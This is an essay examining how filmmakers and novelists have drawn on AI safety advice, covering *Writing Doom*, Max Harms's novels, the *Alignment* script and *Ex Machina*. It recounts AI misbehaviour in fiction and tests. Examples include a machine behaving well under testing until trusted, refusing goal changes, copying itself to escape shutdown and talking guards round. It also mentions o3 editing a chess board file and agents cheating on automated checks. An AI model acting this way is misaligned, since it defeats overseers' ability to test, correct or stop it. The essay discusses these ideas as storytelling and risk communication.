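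People who call for hopeful stories about AI often have human readers in mind. Pat Pataranutaporn of the MIT Media Lab asked in Scientific American, "Why can't we imagine science fiction that gives us hope?" He co-authored a study which found that people who expect a manipulative chatbot tend to get one, because their suspicion affects how they talk to it. The Future of Life Institute helped set up a contest for television scripts about fair uses of AI. The winning script still includes a murder, in a town where an AI serves everyone equally.

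A writer can put a treacherous AI and a trustworthy one in the same plot. Many of the documents that worked best for Tice and colleagues show an AI considering a harmful option and rejecting it, which also makes a dramatic scene. In the Quartermaster story, the program could ask the railway's booking system to send the troop trains for repairs they don't need. The booking system could see that the request would improve its own maintenance figures, refuse it anyway, and leave a message for Sergeant Marsh, giving her a reason to start writing things down on paper.

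## Have writers close to the AI safety community followed the advice?

A few people who know the safety arguments firsthand have made films and written novels. The best documented case is Suzy Shepherd, a British film editor. According to her profile on Shortverse, a short-film site, she mostly makes documentary and factual work for clients such as the University of Oxford and the BBC. In her short film *Writing Doom* (2024), television writers have to make a superintelligence the villain of their next season and find that they can't.

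### The argument in the writers' room

The show in the film is a political drama about British intelligence. Its head writer, Jerry, insists that it isn't science fiction. Max, the newest member of his team, is doing a PhD in machine learning. His fan fiction about the show was so popular that readers petitioned for him to join.

The writers begin with the dangers they have heard of: chatbots (which Jerry dismisses as "token predictors"), mass unemployment, criminals with AI weapons, biased algorithms and autonomous drones. Max objects that none of these is a superintelligence, though he doesn't say that any of them is harmless. With a real superintelligence, the villain would be the intelligence itself, whoever was using it. Jerry and Max both think it would make a bad villain, Jerry because it is too easy to defeat and Max because it is impossible to defeat. Somebody compares it to using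 humans as the villains in a film about ants. Somebody else remembers that the cartoon *Antz* did this, but gave the ants human intelligence to compensate. Most AI films even the odds by making the machine less intelligent instead.

The next objection is that a machine can't want anything, so it would have no motive. Gail, the show's technology consultant, says people also talk about genes "wanting" us to survive, and the word is useful shorthand for acting as if one had a goal. Max then asks what Stockfish, the chess program, would do if it were clever enough to raise its chance of winning by any means available. It could take over the world's computers and electricity to study more chess, and millions would starve as hospitals and food supplies failed. A machine told to increase happiness, which one writer defines as dopamine, might keep a trillion rats in cages and feed them heroin.

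One of the writers concedes that a chess program is unlikely to do this. Editing the board file, as o3 did in Palisade's chess test, is less serious and more believable.

The film then takes only a few lines to move beyond the genie story, the badly worded wish that one of Bard's commenters wanted to retire. Jerry objects that such a clever machine would know what they meant. Gail replies that people know what their genes "meant" by sex, and invented condoms anyway. Max adds that developers don't really tell a model to follow human values. They watch it in training and give it a thumbs up or a thumbs down, so they can't tell whether its good behaviour will last.

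Jerry suggests switching the machine off when it starts to behave suspiciously. Max asks him to imagine a five-year-old who inherits a billion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child can test the candidates, but they all know they are being tested, and a thief will behave well until he controls the company. The child is more likely to choose the thief, because an honest adult would forbid ice cream for dinner. This last point improves on the usual account of the treacherous turn, because it shows how a test can favour the wrong candidate even when it is carried out.

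The writers try several ways of beating the machine, most of them in a game that sets Team Human against Team ASI (artificial superintelligence):

| Human plan | Reply |
|---|---|
| Lock it in an underground computer with no internet | It would talk its guards round, as Einstein would if Neanderthals held him prisoner |
| Ask it to accept a better goal | "The ASI says no", just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill |
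| Change its code by force | It has already copied itself onto a million hard drives |
| Turn off the power everywhere | The whole world would have to agree to this, against an enemy it can't see |

Jerry complains more than once that the others keep winning by playing the "smartass" card. He has a point, because nobody in the room has decided what this machine can't do, so Team ASI has an answer to everything. Gail gives a better reply to the first plan, arguing that nobody would lock the machine up because companies were already connecting their models to the internet. The open internet connection in AISI's later test of Claude Mythos 5 supports this argument.

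The best speech about motive comes from a writer who loves music. He says human hearing developed to tell us about our surroundings, not to let us enjoy guitar riffs, but we wouldn't give up music if we learned that our love of it was an evolutionary mistake. For the machine, destroying us might be like cutting down a tree to make a guitar. Hermann argued that film-makers need a human drama, and this speech gives the machine a motive that an audience can feel even if the machine feels nothing.

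Jerry then demands to know how it would kill everyone. Max says he doesn't know, any more than he knows which moves Stockfish will use to beat him. This is Vinge's old solution of keeping the clever plan offstage. A stronger version of the scene, suggested by a viewer, appears among the comments in Pluimers (2025), *Writing Doom*, a programmer's blog post about the film. In it, Max writes down one possible plan and passes it to Gail, after Jerry has agreed that she must never reveal it. She reads the plan, swears, and says there is no way to stop it. Jerry asks to see it, and Max and Gail both shout "NO".

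One of the writers protests that the fight isn't fair. Another answers that stories train people to expect every fight to be winnable, but in the real world people sometimes lose. Jerry refuses to give the machine an off switch and have the heroes throw something into a volcano. He calls the producers, who tell him to drop the "super" and do a normal AI story. The team decides to set the season in the present and make it about people trying to stop an arms race before anyone builds a superintelligence.

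*Writing Doom* states most of the advice on motive, bodies and capability but doesn't have to follow it, because no machine ever appears. The writers in the film reach roughly the conclusion that Campbell gave Vinge, that nobody can write this story, so they choose a different one. Their new season, with its regulators and researchers, is close to several of the stories that Noessel found nobody was telling.

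### How Shepherd wrote it

Shepherd described how she made the film in *Suzy Shepherd on Imagining Superintelligence and "Writing Doom"*, a podcast interview that the Future of Life Institute released in November 2024. She made it for a contest the institute ran, and set it in one room because she had little time. To prepare, she watched *12 Angry Men* and *Mass*, two films in which people sit at a table and talk.

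Watching clever people fail to argue their way out of the problem had made her afraid of AI, which no big action scene had ever done. The most frightening was Yudkowsky on a podcast, who "was really scary because he was scared". She wanted to reproduce that fear. When the interviewer asked how she fitted a complicated idea into one line, she said she stole the lines. The chess comparison came from a talk, probably one of Yudkowsky's, and another line came from a forum comment she could no longer find.

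Shepherd had read Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2018 and thought she understood the subject. Then she wrote a line in which somebody says they can just turn the machine off, and wondered whether they could. After that, whenever she didn't understand something, she had another character call it silly or contrived, then read until Max could answer. Jerry's objections sound real because she had recently held some of them herself. Other writers could easily copy this method.

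A friend of Shepherd's, an AI safety researcher, checked the first draft line by line and approved it. Shepherd assumed the script was now accurate and that everyone in the field agreed. About a week before the shoot, she showed it to a second reader, who liked it but told her she had missed the main point, the treacherous turn, without which the rest was interesting but not worrying. She then added the speech about the five-year-old, which she admits is "a little bit more shoehorned" than the rest.

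The second reader also disliked several things that the first had praised, and questioned a sentence that Shepherd had copied from the contest's own web page. Shepherd kept the sentence. She thought the first reader had been checking the script against the ideas in Bostrom's 2014 book, while the second had language models in mind. A novelist who consults a single researcher could easily mistake that person's view for the field's, as Shepherd did at first.

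Shepherd didn't accept every correction. She kept the line "ChatGPT wants to be helpful", which the second reader had objected to, because the character who says it is no expert. Some of the suggested rewordings were more accurate but sounded like a philosophy paper. She took the advice to let Max doubt himself, and near the end he admits that the arguments are fuzzy and that maybe it won't happen. One viewer called that "maybe" the most terrifying line in the film.

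Shepherd used humour because when she tried to talk to people about AI risk, they tended to say "okay, sure" and ask what she wanted for lunch. She wanted the film to be worth watching even for people who came away no more interested in AI. She gave the writers different ages and outlooks so that different viewers would hear their own objections from someone at the table. She also tried to connect the argument to something each writer already cared about, as with the music lover. Max usually introduces an idea and the others extend it or make fun of it, which keeps him from lecturing for long.

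Her sources were Bostrom, talks, the contest page and friends who work on AI. She doesn't mention Bard's list or any other guide for fiction writers. She got the advice from arguments about AI, from conversations, and from two people willing to read a script.

Shepherd decided against giving Max an opponent who was also an expert. She thought plenty of people were already saying that AI was fine, and she would have had to write counter-arguments that she found weak. This choice makes the film clearer, but it leaves nobody at the table to raise Zador's point that other people might retaliate, or LeCun's that a second machine could stop the first. Shepherd herself felt that any film with a message was a bit like propaganda, because she knew she could have made an equally good film about how AI risk doesn't matter.

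### Who watched it

The contest attracted more than 180 entries, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024). The institute had planned five prizes of $10,000 but added a grand prize of $20,000 because *Writing Doom* impressed it so much. However, the contest was for educational material, and the judges were specialists in the science and communication of AI risk. Their votes are good evidence that the film explains the arguments well, but not of how it affects viewers who have never heard those arguments.

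In the interview, Shepherd said that people don't really watch short films, and that she had seen friends put interesting ones on YouTube and get 12 views. By October 2026, *Writing Doom* had 1.2 million views, according to her funding request, *Development time for next film project*. That is impressive for a 27-minute conversation. A non-fiction video on the same subject by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, had passed 10 million views by March 2026, about eight times as many. But the charity has a permanent video team and a regular presenter, so the gap doesn't show whether fiction or documentary works better.

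Far fewer than a million people work on AI safety, so most of the views must have come from outside the field. It is harder to say whether those viewers were already interested in the subject. The comments Pluimers chose to quote include one from somebody who had worked on machine learning since long before the chatbot craze, one from a student of the subject, and one from a viewer who tells everyone to read Bostrom. *Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025), a LinkedIn post, is by a viewer who found the film in a YouTube feed, watched to the end of the credits, and recommended it to people of any background because the one AI researcher in it doesn't talk like one. People who know a subject are more likely to comment on a film about it, so they probably make up a smaller share of the audience than of the commenters.

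### *Seat at the Table*

The Future of Life Institute and the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, paid for Shepherd's second AI film, *Seat at the Table*, which she had finished by October 2026. In the film, Eva visits her father's AI company and meets Liam, its flagship system, whom she imagines as a polite and very clever child. Her father's co-founder says Liam 7 is too dangerous to release, and Eva begins to wonder whether her father can control what he has made.

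In the 2024 interview, Shepherd laughed off the idea of a child character, saying that you should never work with children or animals, but she thought it might be interesting next time if she had more money. The new film reverses the roles in the five-year-old's company, so that the AI is the child and adults are in charge. Giving the machine a child's face is Eva's idea, so the audience can grow fond of Liam without the script claiming that he has a child's feelings. Without that explanation, the face might seem like the sort of thing the advisers complain about.

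Shepherd wanted to reach people who know fairly little about AI. In her announcement of *Seat at the Table* on the Effective Altruism Forum, she writes that the early drafts focused more on the risks, and that she struggled with them. She then realised that she had come to the subject because it was interesting as well as important. Adding a sense of wonder to the script helped her get past this, and she thinks it made the film much better.

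Shepherd has also come to think that AI stories, including her own, tend to be so gloomy that they discourage people from acting. The usual remedy is a hopeful vision of the future, but that does almost nothing for her, so she wants to try "making prevention sexy" instead. Jerry's team also settles on prevention in *Writing Doom*, which ends just as they start to plan the season.

She still has little evidence to judge by. She asked forum members to show *Seat at the Table* to people they wished understood AI better and to report back, because she finds it hard to gauge a film's effect on viewers who know little about the subject. She said similar reports about *Writing Doom* had been extremely helpful. But forum members will probably show the new film mostly to friends and relatives, who may be kinder about it than strangers.

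### Max Harms's novels

Max Harms is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so he didn't need to find one to check his drafts. The narrator of *Crystal Society* (2016), the first novel in his Crystal trilogy, is an AI whose goal is to understand humans and win their adoration. She shares a robot called Socrates with several siblings, each of whom has a different goal.

Her motive is close to what the advisers ask for. She has no grudge against anyone, and her goal makes her charming and attentive whether or not that is good for the people she charms. Her goal also deals with the difficulty of writing an opponent who has no feelings, since a machine that needs people to love it will study them as closely as a novelist does. The story presents Thorstad's point that an agent may have several goals that restrain one another as a family quarrel.

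Armstrong would have cut the robot, but Harms uses it well, because the siblings share one body and must bargain over what it does. The narrator also has to learn about people as she goes, so a human author can write her believably, at least at first.

When Harms began writing about AI, an ordinary conversation with a computer was still science fiction. By 2025, when *Red Heart* came out, anyone could have one, and Harms complained that there were "approximately zero" stories grounded in existing technology. In most recent fiction, he wrote, the AI was at best a weird human. He was also tired of robots that discover nature, which he considered about as bad as robots that melt down when they hear a paradox. He didn't think *Red Heart* was the great AI novel he was asking for, but said he was trying.

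*Red Heart* is about a secret Chinese project to build an AGI. Its makers want the machine to be corrigible, meaning that it lets the people in charge correct it or switch it off, an idea Harms has also worked on in his research. This motive is an unusual choice, because most of the plots the advisers suggest begin with a machine that resists being switched off. If a machine reliably accepts correction, the danger depends on who corrects it, and a novelist can explore that question through a government, a laboratory and a spy.

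Harms has said that he put out the Crystal books with minimal effort and gave the first one away. He hoped *Red Heart* would have broader appeal, so he approached literary agents, but very few were interested. One explained that a white author would struggle to find a publisher for a novel about China and would probably need a Chinese co-author. She thought the book might reach shops in 2027 at best. That was far too slow for a story about AI, so he published it himself, which left him dependent on readers recommending it to one another. The agent's objection had nothing to do with how the AI in the book behaved, so the episode is poor evidence that accuracy puts publishers off.

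Several people who work on AI safety have told Harms that *Crystal Society* made them aware of the risks. A reader who commented on his essay called the trilogy a major reason for becoming concerned, and said it had explained the difference between a faster mind and a better one, which led the reader to Bostrom's work. The trilogy therefore reached some people who weren't already worried about AI. But Harms hears mainly from readers who went on to join his field, since someone who enjoyed the novel and then forgot about AI has no reason to write to him.

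### What it cost them

Shepherd and Harms accepted different limits to keep their stories accurate. Shepherd's *Writing Doom* has no AI character and gets its tension from clever people losing an argument, which would be hard to repeat in a second film. Harms told his story from the AI's point of view, so he had to keep a strange mind engaging for a whole novel. He has room to show the AI's goal at work, whereas Shepherd's character Max can only describe one. But readers need several evenings with the novel before it rewards them, while *Writing Doom* is free and takes less than half an hour.

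A third arrangement is to put the researcher on the writing team. A 2025 funding page on Manifund, a site where projects ask for grants, describes a planned feature film with Raymond Douglas as co-writer and Jan Kulveit as adviser. Both researchers have written about people gradually losing control to AI. The plan for the first phase included consultations with safety experts and audience research while the script was still in draft. Shepherd, by contrast, met her second reader a week before the shoot, when she had time to add one speech but not to rebuild the film around it.

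## Have writers outside that community taken it up?

Shepherd named her sources and said which corrections she had accepted, so anyone can trace the advice in her script. Few professional novelists and screenwriters document outside advice this clearly.

### Four kinds of evidence

A writer counts as having taken up the advice only if the finished work visibly uses it, or if the writer credits an adviser or explains where an idea came from. Knowing the safety arguments, perhaps from a newspaper, is too common by now to mean much. Contact with somebody able to advise proves little, because a writer can listen and change nothing.

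A similar plot isn't enough to show that a writer used the advice. HAL put its mission before its crew in 1968, long before anyone was advising screenwriters to give machines that sort of motive. Suppose that 10 out of 100 AI thrillers are by writers who took advice, and that a machine does harm in pursuit of a goal in 80% of those scripts and 30% of the others. That makes 8 scripts by advised writers and 27 by unadvised ones, so the chance that any one of these 35 writers took advice is only 23%.

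A rarer feature is better evidence. If 20% of the advised writers and 1% of the others have a character explain what "alignment" means, a script with that explanation has about a 69% chance of coming from an advised writer.

### How an expert gets into a writers' room

Television writers can already get help with medical facts from Hollywood, Health & Society, a programme at the University of Southern California. The programme reports more than 4,800 inquiries from writers and over 2,600 aired storylines for which it supplied information or experts (Hollywood, Health & Society, 2024). Its director, Kate Folb, describes the service in Script Magazine's *In the Interest of Accuracy*. For example, a writer calls to say that a character will get leukaemia and asks about life expectancy. The staff send research, put the writer in touch with a practitioner, or arrange for an expert to talk to the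 whole team.

The programme has held panels on AI, but its method works better for storylines about leukaemia than for ones about misalignment, because a doctor can give a prognosis that most other doctors would accept. Shepherd's two readers disagreed about the same script.

Timing is a bigger problem. According to Pop Culture Collaborative's *The MOVE writers room at the U.S./Mexico border*, television writers typically work together eight hours a day, five days a week, for months. Experts visit occasionally, usually briefly, and often only once the concept of the series is firmly in place. At that stage a doctor can still correct a dose, but an AI researcher can probably correct only the jargon and not a machine's hatred of humanity, because the machine's motive is part of the concept.

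Several organisations have tried to reach writers earlier. *Center for Science and the Imagination and Open Technology Institute launch* (ASU News, 2018) announced AI Policy Futures, a project to find new stories about AI by combining research, science fiction and technology policy. Its organisers complained that people kept recycling *I, Robot* and *The Terminator*. Gardels explains in *Hollywood’s Take On AI* that the Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, set up Studio B to work with the entertainment industry. Plausible Studios, a collective of writers with experience in machine learning, forecasting, policy and journalism, offers consulting on stories about AI, but its website lists no clients or credits.

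The Future of Life Institute has had a direct route to screenwriters for some time. Scientific American reports that the institute helped set up a contest for television scripts, with Hollywood, Health & Society as a partner. But the institute's October 2022 brief asked for pilots set in a positive future, so a script about a plausible disaster would not have fit.

A later grant is much closer to the advice. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Narrative Project* (2026) describes a $250,000 grant, partly to engage storytellers to cover AI safety in the mass media. Romain Vakilitabar leads the project, and the collaborators are PopShift and two groups interested in technology governance, Metagov and RadicalXChange. Vakilitabar is also executive director of Pathos Labs, the non-profit that runs PopShift, according to the Council for Inclusive Capitalism's *Pathos Labs*.

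PopShift introduces television writers to experts. A page about the work of its head of community, also titled *PopShift*, mentions showrunners and writers from *Mad Men*, *Grey's Anatomy* and *Succession*. MovingWorlds, which matches volunteers with organisations, reports that PopShift has made more than 2,700 connections between experts and writers since 2020. Both pages list subjects such as climate change, criminal justice and immigration, but neither lists AI.

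PopShift largely uses "experts" to mean people who have lived through a problem. This is an awkward fit for misalignment because nobody has lived through the catastrophe that most worries the advisers. By late 2026, though, PopShift could have invited an engineer who was at Hugging Face during the agents' attack, or somebody who lost a place in a gym class to another person's software. Either might be more useful to a writer than a theorist, though less useful for a story about the end of the world.

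PopShift's use of the grant is not on the public record. The institute published the award in May 2026 without breaking it down by collaborator, and no show or writer has been publicly linked to it. Seven months is a short time in television, so a series that began with one of these meetings might not have a title yet.

### Eleven people at Stanford

The best-documented meeting between AI researchers and film-makers was a workshop that Levent led at Stanford University in the summer of 2024. Its booklet, *Stories for the Future*, lists five writer-film-makers and six researchers. One researcher, Esin Durmus, worked at Anthropic, and the other five were at Stanford. The morning talks covered subjects such as persuasion by language models, simulated societies and the history of "giant brains", and none of their titles mentions misalignment.

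In the afternoon, the organisers paired researchers with film-makers. Each researcher brought one of their own papers, and the exercise turned it into a scene:

| Step | Time | What the pair did |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the paper | 10 minutes | Looked for its central tension and what was at stake |
| List the consequences | 10 minutes | Wrote down direct effects on society, then the effects of those effects |
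| Build a world | 10 minutes | Chose one consequence and asked how it would change money, families, travel and entertainment |
| Find a person | 10 minutes | Invented somebody who lives in that world and is unsettled by it |
| Write | 40 minutes | Wrote three pages with a human character and some form of AI |

Nobody used a language model to write or to think of ideas. A second rule barred scenes about AI as a threat, about whether an AI is a person, or about humans threatening an AI's personhood. Levent wanted to avoid stories that set people against a humanlike machine, and the advisers also object to those stories. But the rule also excluded stories about a machine that does harm without hating anyone, which are the main kind the advisers recommend.

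Film-maker Sophie Barthes, whose film *The Pod Generation* opened at Sundance in 2023, worked with John Thickstun. His paper was about watermarking, which hides a signal in machine-written text so that people can later tell where it came from. Their scene, "SAM", takes place in 2124, when everybody writes with watermarked AI. An analyst at a company called ClosedAI finds a document that has no watermark because a person wrote it without AI. The mystery follows from the research, and an audience could enjoy it without knowing the mathematics.

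In Stanford HAI's *Exploring the Ethics of AI through Narrative* (2025), an interview with the pair, Thickstun said the exercise gave him "a lot of empathy for screenwriters who get technology wrong". He wanted to be faithful to his own idea but found that drama easily took over. Barthes thought the session was far too short and remembered having about ten minutes to write, though Thickstun said it had only felt like ten.

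The organisers had doubts about their rule. Levent writes that a good story needs conflict, and AI was still a source of it in the finished scenes, as an obstructive chatbot in one and as the reason people had retreated into isolation in another. She also reports a worry that a workshop that avoided dystopias would produce propaganda for AI. Thickstun had arrived hoping for more positive stories, but somebody told him it was hard to write them without feeling like a shill for the companies, and he was still thinking about that months later. Barthes said she preferred truthful stories to hopeful ones.

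Without the rule, the same steps would suit a misalignment plot well. A pair could begin with a paper on agents that cheat on automated checks. A direct consequence is that a hospital can no longer trust its software's reports of finished work, and an indirect one is that it pays retired nurses to check in person. The person unsettled by that world is a nurse who has found nothing wrong for six months and is about to lose the job. The exercise takes less than an hour and happens before anyone has settled on a concept, whereas television experts are usually invited later.

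Barthes met the writer Alexander Weinstein at the weekend workshop, and by April 2025 they were thinking of developing a futuristic project about AI. If they make it, it will have a documented link to AI researchers, though the evidence from the workshop suggests that the researchers talked to them about subjects other than misalignment.

### A three-million-dollar script

At the end of 2024, two production companies bought *Alignment*, a spec script (one written without a commission) by Natan Dotan, a newcomer to film. TheWrap's *Fifth Season, Makeready Acquire AI Spec Script ‘Alignment’ in 7-Figure Deal* put his first payment at $1.25 million, which is five times the Future of Life Institute's whole grant, and his total at $3 million if the film gets made. Other reports put the total at $3.25 million.

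Film Stories' *Alignment*, an article by someone who had read the script, gives the plot. Lamda, a company much like OpenAI, is celebrating the release of a chatbot called Lamda4 a couple of days before Christmas. The company badly needs an investor's money, and any bad press might scare the investor off. After the company fires a manager called Alan, a young engineer called Peter looks into Alan's research and finds signs that Lamda4 is manipulating the stock market to raise the company's profits. Meanwhile, airports are in chaos and oil prices are swinging. Peter and two allies have to persuade their colleagues to switch the system off.

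When somebody asks whether Lamda4 is sentient, Peter replies that this hardly matters compared with its alignment, meaning whether it is doing what its makers intended. Its makers told it to maximise user engagement, and a bankrupt company has no users to engage, so propping up the company's finances is a sensible step towards that goal. The story has no robots, and nearly all the action takes place in offices.

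The script closely matches the advisers' recommendations on motive, bodies and the role of the company. It departs from them in one respect: in TheWrap's summary, the colleagues who need persuading are "profit-obsessed", a stock figure Harms complained about. Film Stories also criticized the script for moving so fast that its characters risk seeming as mechanical as the system they want to shut down.

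The title and Peter's explanation visibly use ideas from AI safety, since "alignment" in this sense is the field's own term, but they don't show where Dotan got the idea. TheWrap, citing The Hollywood Reporter, reports that he has a doctorate in sociology, knows computer simulations and data science, and was chief analytics officer at several advertising and media agencies. Someone with that job would know what happens when people chase engagement figures, whether or not he had read LessWrong.

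The story of the sale doesn't involve an AI adviser either. Scriptshadow's *A 3 million dollar spec sale*, again drawing on The Hollywood Reporter, recounts that Dotan finished the script and called one of the two people he knew in Hollywood. That call led to two managers, who signed him after a video call and took the script to market quickly because they expected interest in AI to be brief. An adviser could have helped him before then, but none is named in reports of the deal.

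The sale is, however, good evidence that a producer will pay for a misalignment plot without a villain or a robot army. The buyers were prepared to spend nearly as much on Dotan's script as the $3.5 million it cost to make *Margin Call*, the 2011 banking thriller that *Alignment* closely resembles. They had commercial reasons that have little to do with accuracy, including a topical subject and a story that is cheap to shoot.

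Turning it into a film has taken longer. Joe Wright, the director of *Atonement*, agreed to direct in February 2025, and Dark Horizons' *Joe Wright To Helm AI Thriller “Alignment”* reported that the producers would fast-track it. In 2026, Movie Browser's online film listing, *Alignment*, still gave its status as "Planned". The managers' worry about a short window may have been right, though AI was still in the news by then.

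### The film-maker with an adviser at home

Joseph Gordon-Levitt is directing an AI thriller for Netflix with the working title *2034*. He wrote the script with Kieran Fitzgerald, and both share the story credit with the actor Natasha Lyonne, according to TheWrap's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt’s AI Thriller Lands at Netflix With Rachel McAdams Attached*. Robinson, in *‘2034’ AI Thriller Starring Rachel McAdams to Begin Filming in May 2026*, reported that filming would start in Belgrade on 4 May. Franklin (2026), in *Five More Join Gordon-Levitt's AI Thriller "2034"*, reported that the film was in production that June and still adding actors, including Toni Collette. Netflix hasn't announced a release date, but Robinson expects the film in 2027.

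The makers of Joseph Gordon-Levitt's AI thriller *2034* have kept its plot secret, but its producer Rian Johnson has talked about the research. He told Variety, in remarks repeated in GeekTyrant's *Rian Johnson Calls Joseph Gordon-Levitt's AI Thriller 2034 a "Hell of a Movie"*, that he was no AI expert himself. He valued working with Gordon-Levitt and his wife, Natasha, who "have been in the rooms and had the conversations". Natasha, better known as Tasha McCauley, sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023 and was one of the members who voted to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman.

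Gordon-Levitt's marriage to McCauley gives him closer contact than any hotline could arrange. A consultant reads a draft and leaves, whereas McCauley could presumably raise objections throughout the writing. The marriage also blurs the boundary of the community, since he is a working film-maker and she has served on the board of a leading AI laboratory. But a board member sees different things from an alignment researcher. She may have contributed knowledge of how executives behave under pressure, but little about why a machine would resist them.

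Johnson said the film has a strong perspective but wasn't "just like a TED Talk about AI", because the characters make that perspective messy and emotional. Bard and Sasi gave writers much the same warning about preaching, but nearly every writing teacher does too, so the similarity is not evidence of where Gordon-Levitt got his ideas. A producer's praise during publicity is also weak evidence of what is in the film. Until people can see *2034*, there is evidence of contact and a general statement, but no visible use of the advice.

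Another film, Luca Guadagnino's *Artificial*, is about OpenAI's leaders. Amazon MGM shelved the $40 million drama, and the distributor Neon then brought it to New York, where Bogen saw it. Andrew Garfield plays a scheming Altman, and the moral centre is Ilya Sutskever, the company's former chief scientist. In *We saw ‘Artificial’ before everyone else*, Bogen (2026) took the film as a chilling warning about AI.

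*Artificial* puts the company on screen, as the advisers would like, but a script about OpenAI could hardly do otherwise, and newspapers had covered the company's quarrels at length. Without a named adviser or a statement from the writer, the script is evidence of awareness but not that the writer took up the advice.

### The adviser on *Ex Machina*

Alex Garland's *Ex Machina*, from more than a decade ago, is a much clearer case. While writing the film, Garland read *Embodiment and the Inner Life*, a book about consciousness by Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London. He contacted Shanahan, who became one of the film's scientific advisers. Garland has credited him with correcting a mistake about the Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a human by conversation alone.

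The test became central to the plot. Caleb points out that in a proper Turing test he wouldn't be able to see Ava. Nathan answers that she would pass too easily, and that the real challenge is to show Caleb a robot and find out whether he still thinks she is conscious. Shanahan has since called this the Garland test. The film-makers also hid a tribute to Shanahan on one of the computer screens, where a few lines of code produce the catalogue number of his book when run.

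*Ex Machina* is the model of documented uptake because contact, visible use and a statement by the writer are all present. Garland mainly took up advice about minds. In the 2020 podcast interview *Alex Garland*, Fridman introduces the film through its "deep questions of consciousness and intelligence", which were Shanahan's subjects. Ava's plan to get out of the building would satisfy most of the advisers on misalignment, but stories about prisoners who deceive their jailers are very old, so Garland didn't need a roboticist to write one.

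The case does show that advice works best when it comes early and the writer can choose the adviser. Garland found the book while he was still writing, so Shanahan's subject could shape the premise and a correction could change a scene. He also chose someone whose ideas already interested him, which a writers' room with a visiting expert can't always do.

### What writers tell one another

Most writers will never meet someone like Shanahan and will pick up what they know about AI from colleagues and trade publications. In *Living and Writing in Sci-Fi Times*, an episode of their screenwriting podcast, August and Mazin (2025) asked how anyone can write science fiction when the news keeps overtaking it. August mentioned the AI 2027 scenario, in which the computers have taken over "and it's over for humanity". At the low end, he said, people would just have more of what they already had.

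A screenwriter with a large professional audience clearly knew the scenario within a couple of months of its publication and assumed his guests would follow the reference. But he used it to show how far apart the forecasts were, and nobody discussed why the machines in it turn on people or how a writer might use that. The conversation moved on to jobs, age and optimism.

Their guest, the journalist and screenwriter Max Read, had his own rule, which is to imagine the beautiful future and the most depressing one, then look for the version people will actually get, "the stupid one". The agents of 2026 that deleted other people's files while tidying up fit this rule. Read reached it by reading novels and reporting on technology. It resembles the advisers' idea of fallible companies and clumsy machines, though there is no sign that they helped him reach it.

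Read also told writers to do research. He thought the ordinary viewer was 18 months to two years behind the people at the front of a field, so a writer who talks to the right people can get ahead of the audience. But August spoke of projects that take three or four years to come out, so a writer who starts two years ahead of the audience and takes three will be a year behind by the release. Read answered that a film that depends on getting such details right is probably too specific. Mazin added that nobody who enjoyed *Her* in 2013 was waiting to check its predictions.

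August's solution is the opposite of what the blockbuster post proposed. He was thinking of setting one project in 1992, because characters who can look everything up have no reason to go and talk to anyone. Setting a misalignment plot that early would remove the AI as well as the easy access to information, unless the story is about the people who first decided to connect everything.

*How to Write Science Fiction in the Age of AI* (Ennen, 2026), a guide from the book-review magazine Kirkus, covers similar topics for novelists. Ennen asks them to understand the technology and to be curious about people on both sides of the argument over chatbots. Readers who meet a far-future ChatGPT with an independent personality may well wonder when it developed one, so the author has to explain what AI means in the book, as she would with artificial gravity. Writers who want a sentient machine with no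 connection to real software can ignore all of this.

Explaining what the AI is, as the guide advises, would make a story more plausible, and it fits the idea of settling a machine's abilities in advance. But the guide treats consciousness as the big step between today's software and an interesting character, while Dotan's engineer dismisses the question as irrelevant. Ennen doesn't discuss what a machine might be trying to achieve, or what happens when its owners give it a bank card. Her examples of current AI are predicting text, editing photographs and making videos, although AI agents were already acting for people when she wrote. A novelist who had only this guide and No Film School's warning about stale AI villains would know what to avoid but have little idea what to write instead.

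### The cases side by side

The table shows the four kinds of evidence for each case. "None known" means the coverage described above names nobody, though someone may still have helped.

| Case | Awareness | Contact | Visible use | Credit or statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ex Machina* | Yes | Yes, Shanahan | Yes, on consciousness and testing | Yes |
| "SAM", the Stanford scene | Yes | Yes, Thickstun | Yes, on watermarking | Yes, both names are on it |
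| *Alignment* | Yes | None known | Yes, on misalignment | None known |
| *2034* | Yes | Yes, McCauley | Unreleased | From the producer, in general terms |
| *Artificial* | Yes | None known | Puts the company on screen, but so did the news | None known |
| Scriptnotes episode | Yes | None known | No script to judge | August mentions AI 2027 but not as a source |

*Alignment* is the only work here by an outsider that visibly uses ideas about misalignment, and nobody knows which adviser, if any, suggested them. The advice given for *Ex Machina* and "SAM" is very well documented, but it was about other subjects.

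The lack of a named technical adviser is only weak evidence that *Alignment* has none, because the film is unfinished. Suppose a quarter of AI films have a technical adviser, and one in five of those productions names the adviser before the film is finished. If a film in production has named nobody, the chance that it has an adviser drops only from 25% to 21%. After release, when the credits are public and the writer is giving interviews, perhaps four in five advisers become known. If nobody has been named by then, the chance drops to about 6%.

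Writers and experts also have reasons to keep quiet. A studio may not want a rival to learn what its film is about, and a laboratory employee may not want to explain a screenplay to an employer. The Ankler describes conversations between film-makers and technologists that eventually moved to the campus of the American Film Institute, which Mira Lane, a Google vice-president, liked as neutral ground. Those meetings seem to have been about how AI will affect the film business, but the same people could easily have discussed a plot informally, and the film's credits would not mention it.

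Dotan may not know either where his ideas came from. By the time he sold his script, arguments that began on forums had spread through newspapers, podcasts and the AI labs' own publicity. He could have used Soares's reasoning about goals without having heard of Soares, just as people who have never read Freud talk about denial. Asking him where he first came across the word "alignment" would reveal more about his sources than comparing his plot with the advisers' lists again.
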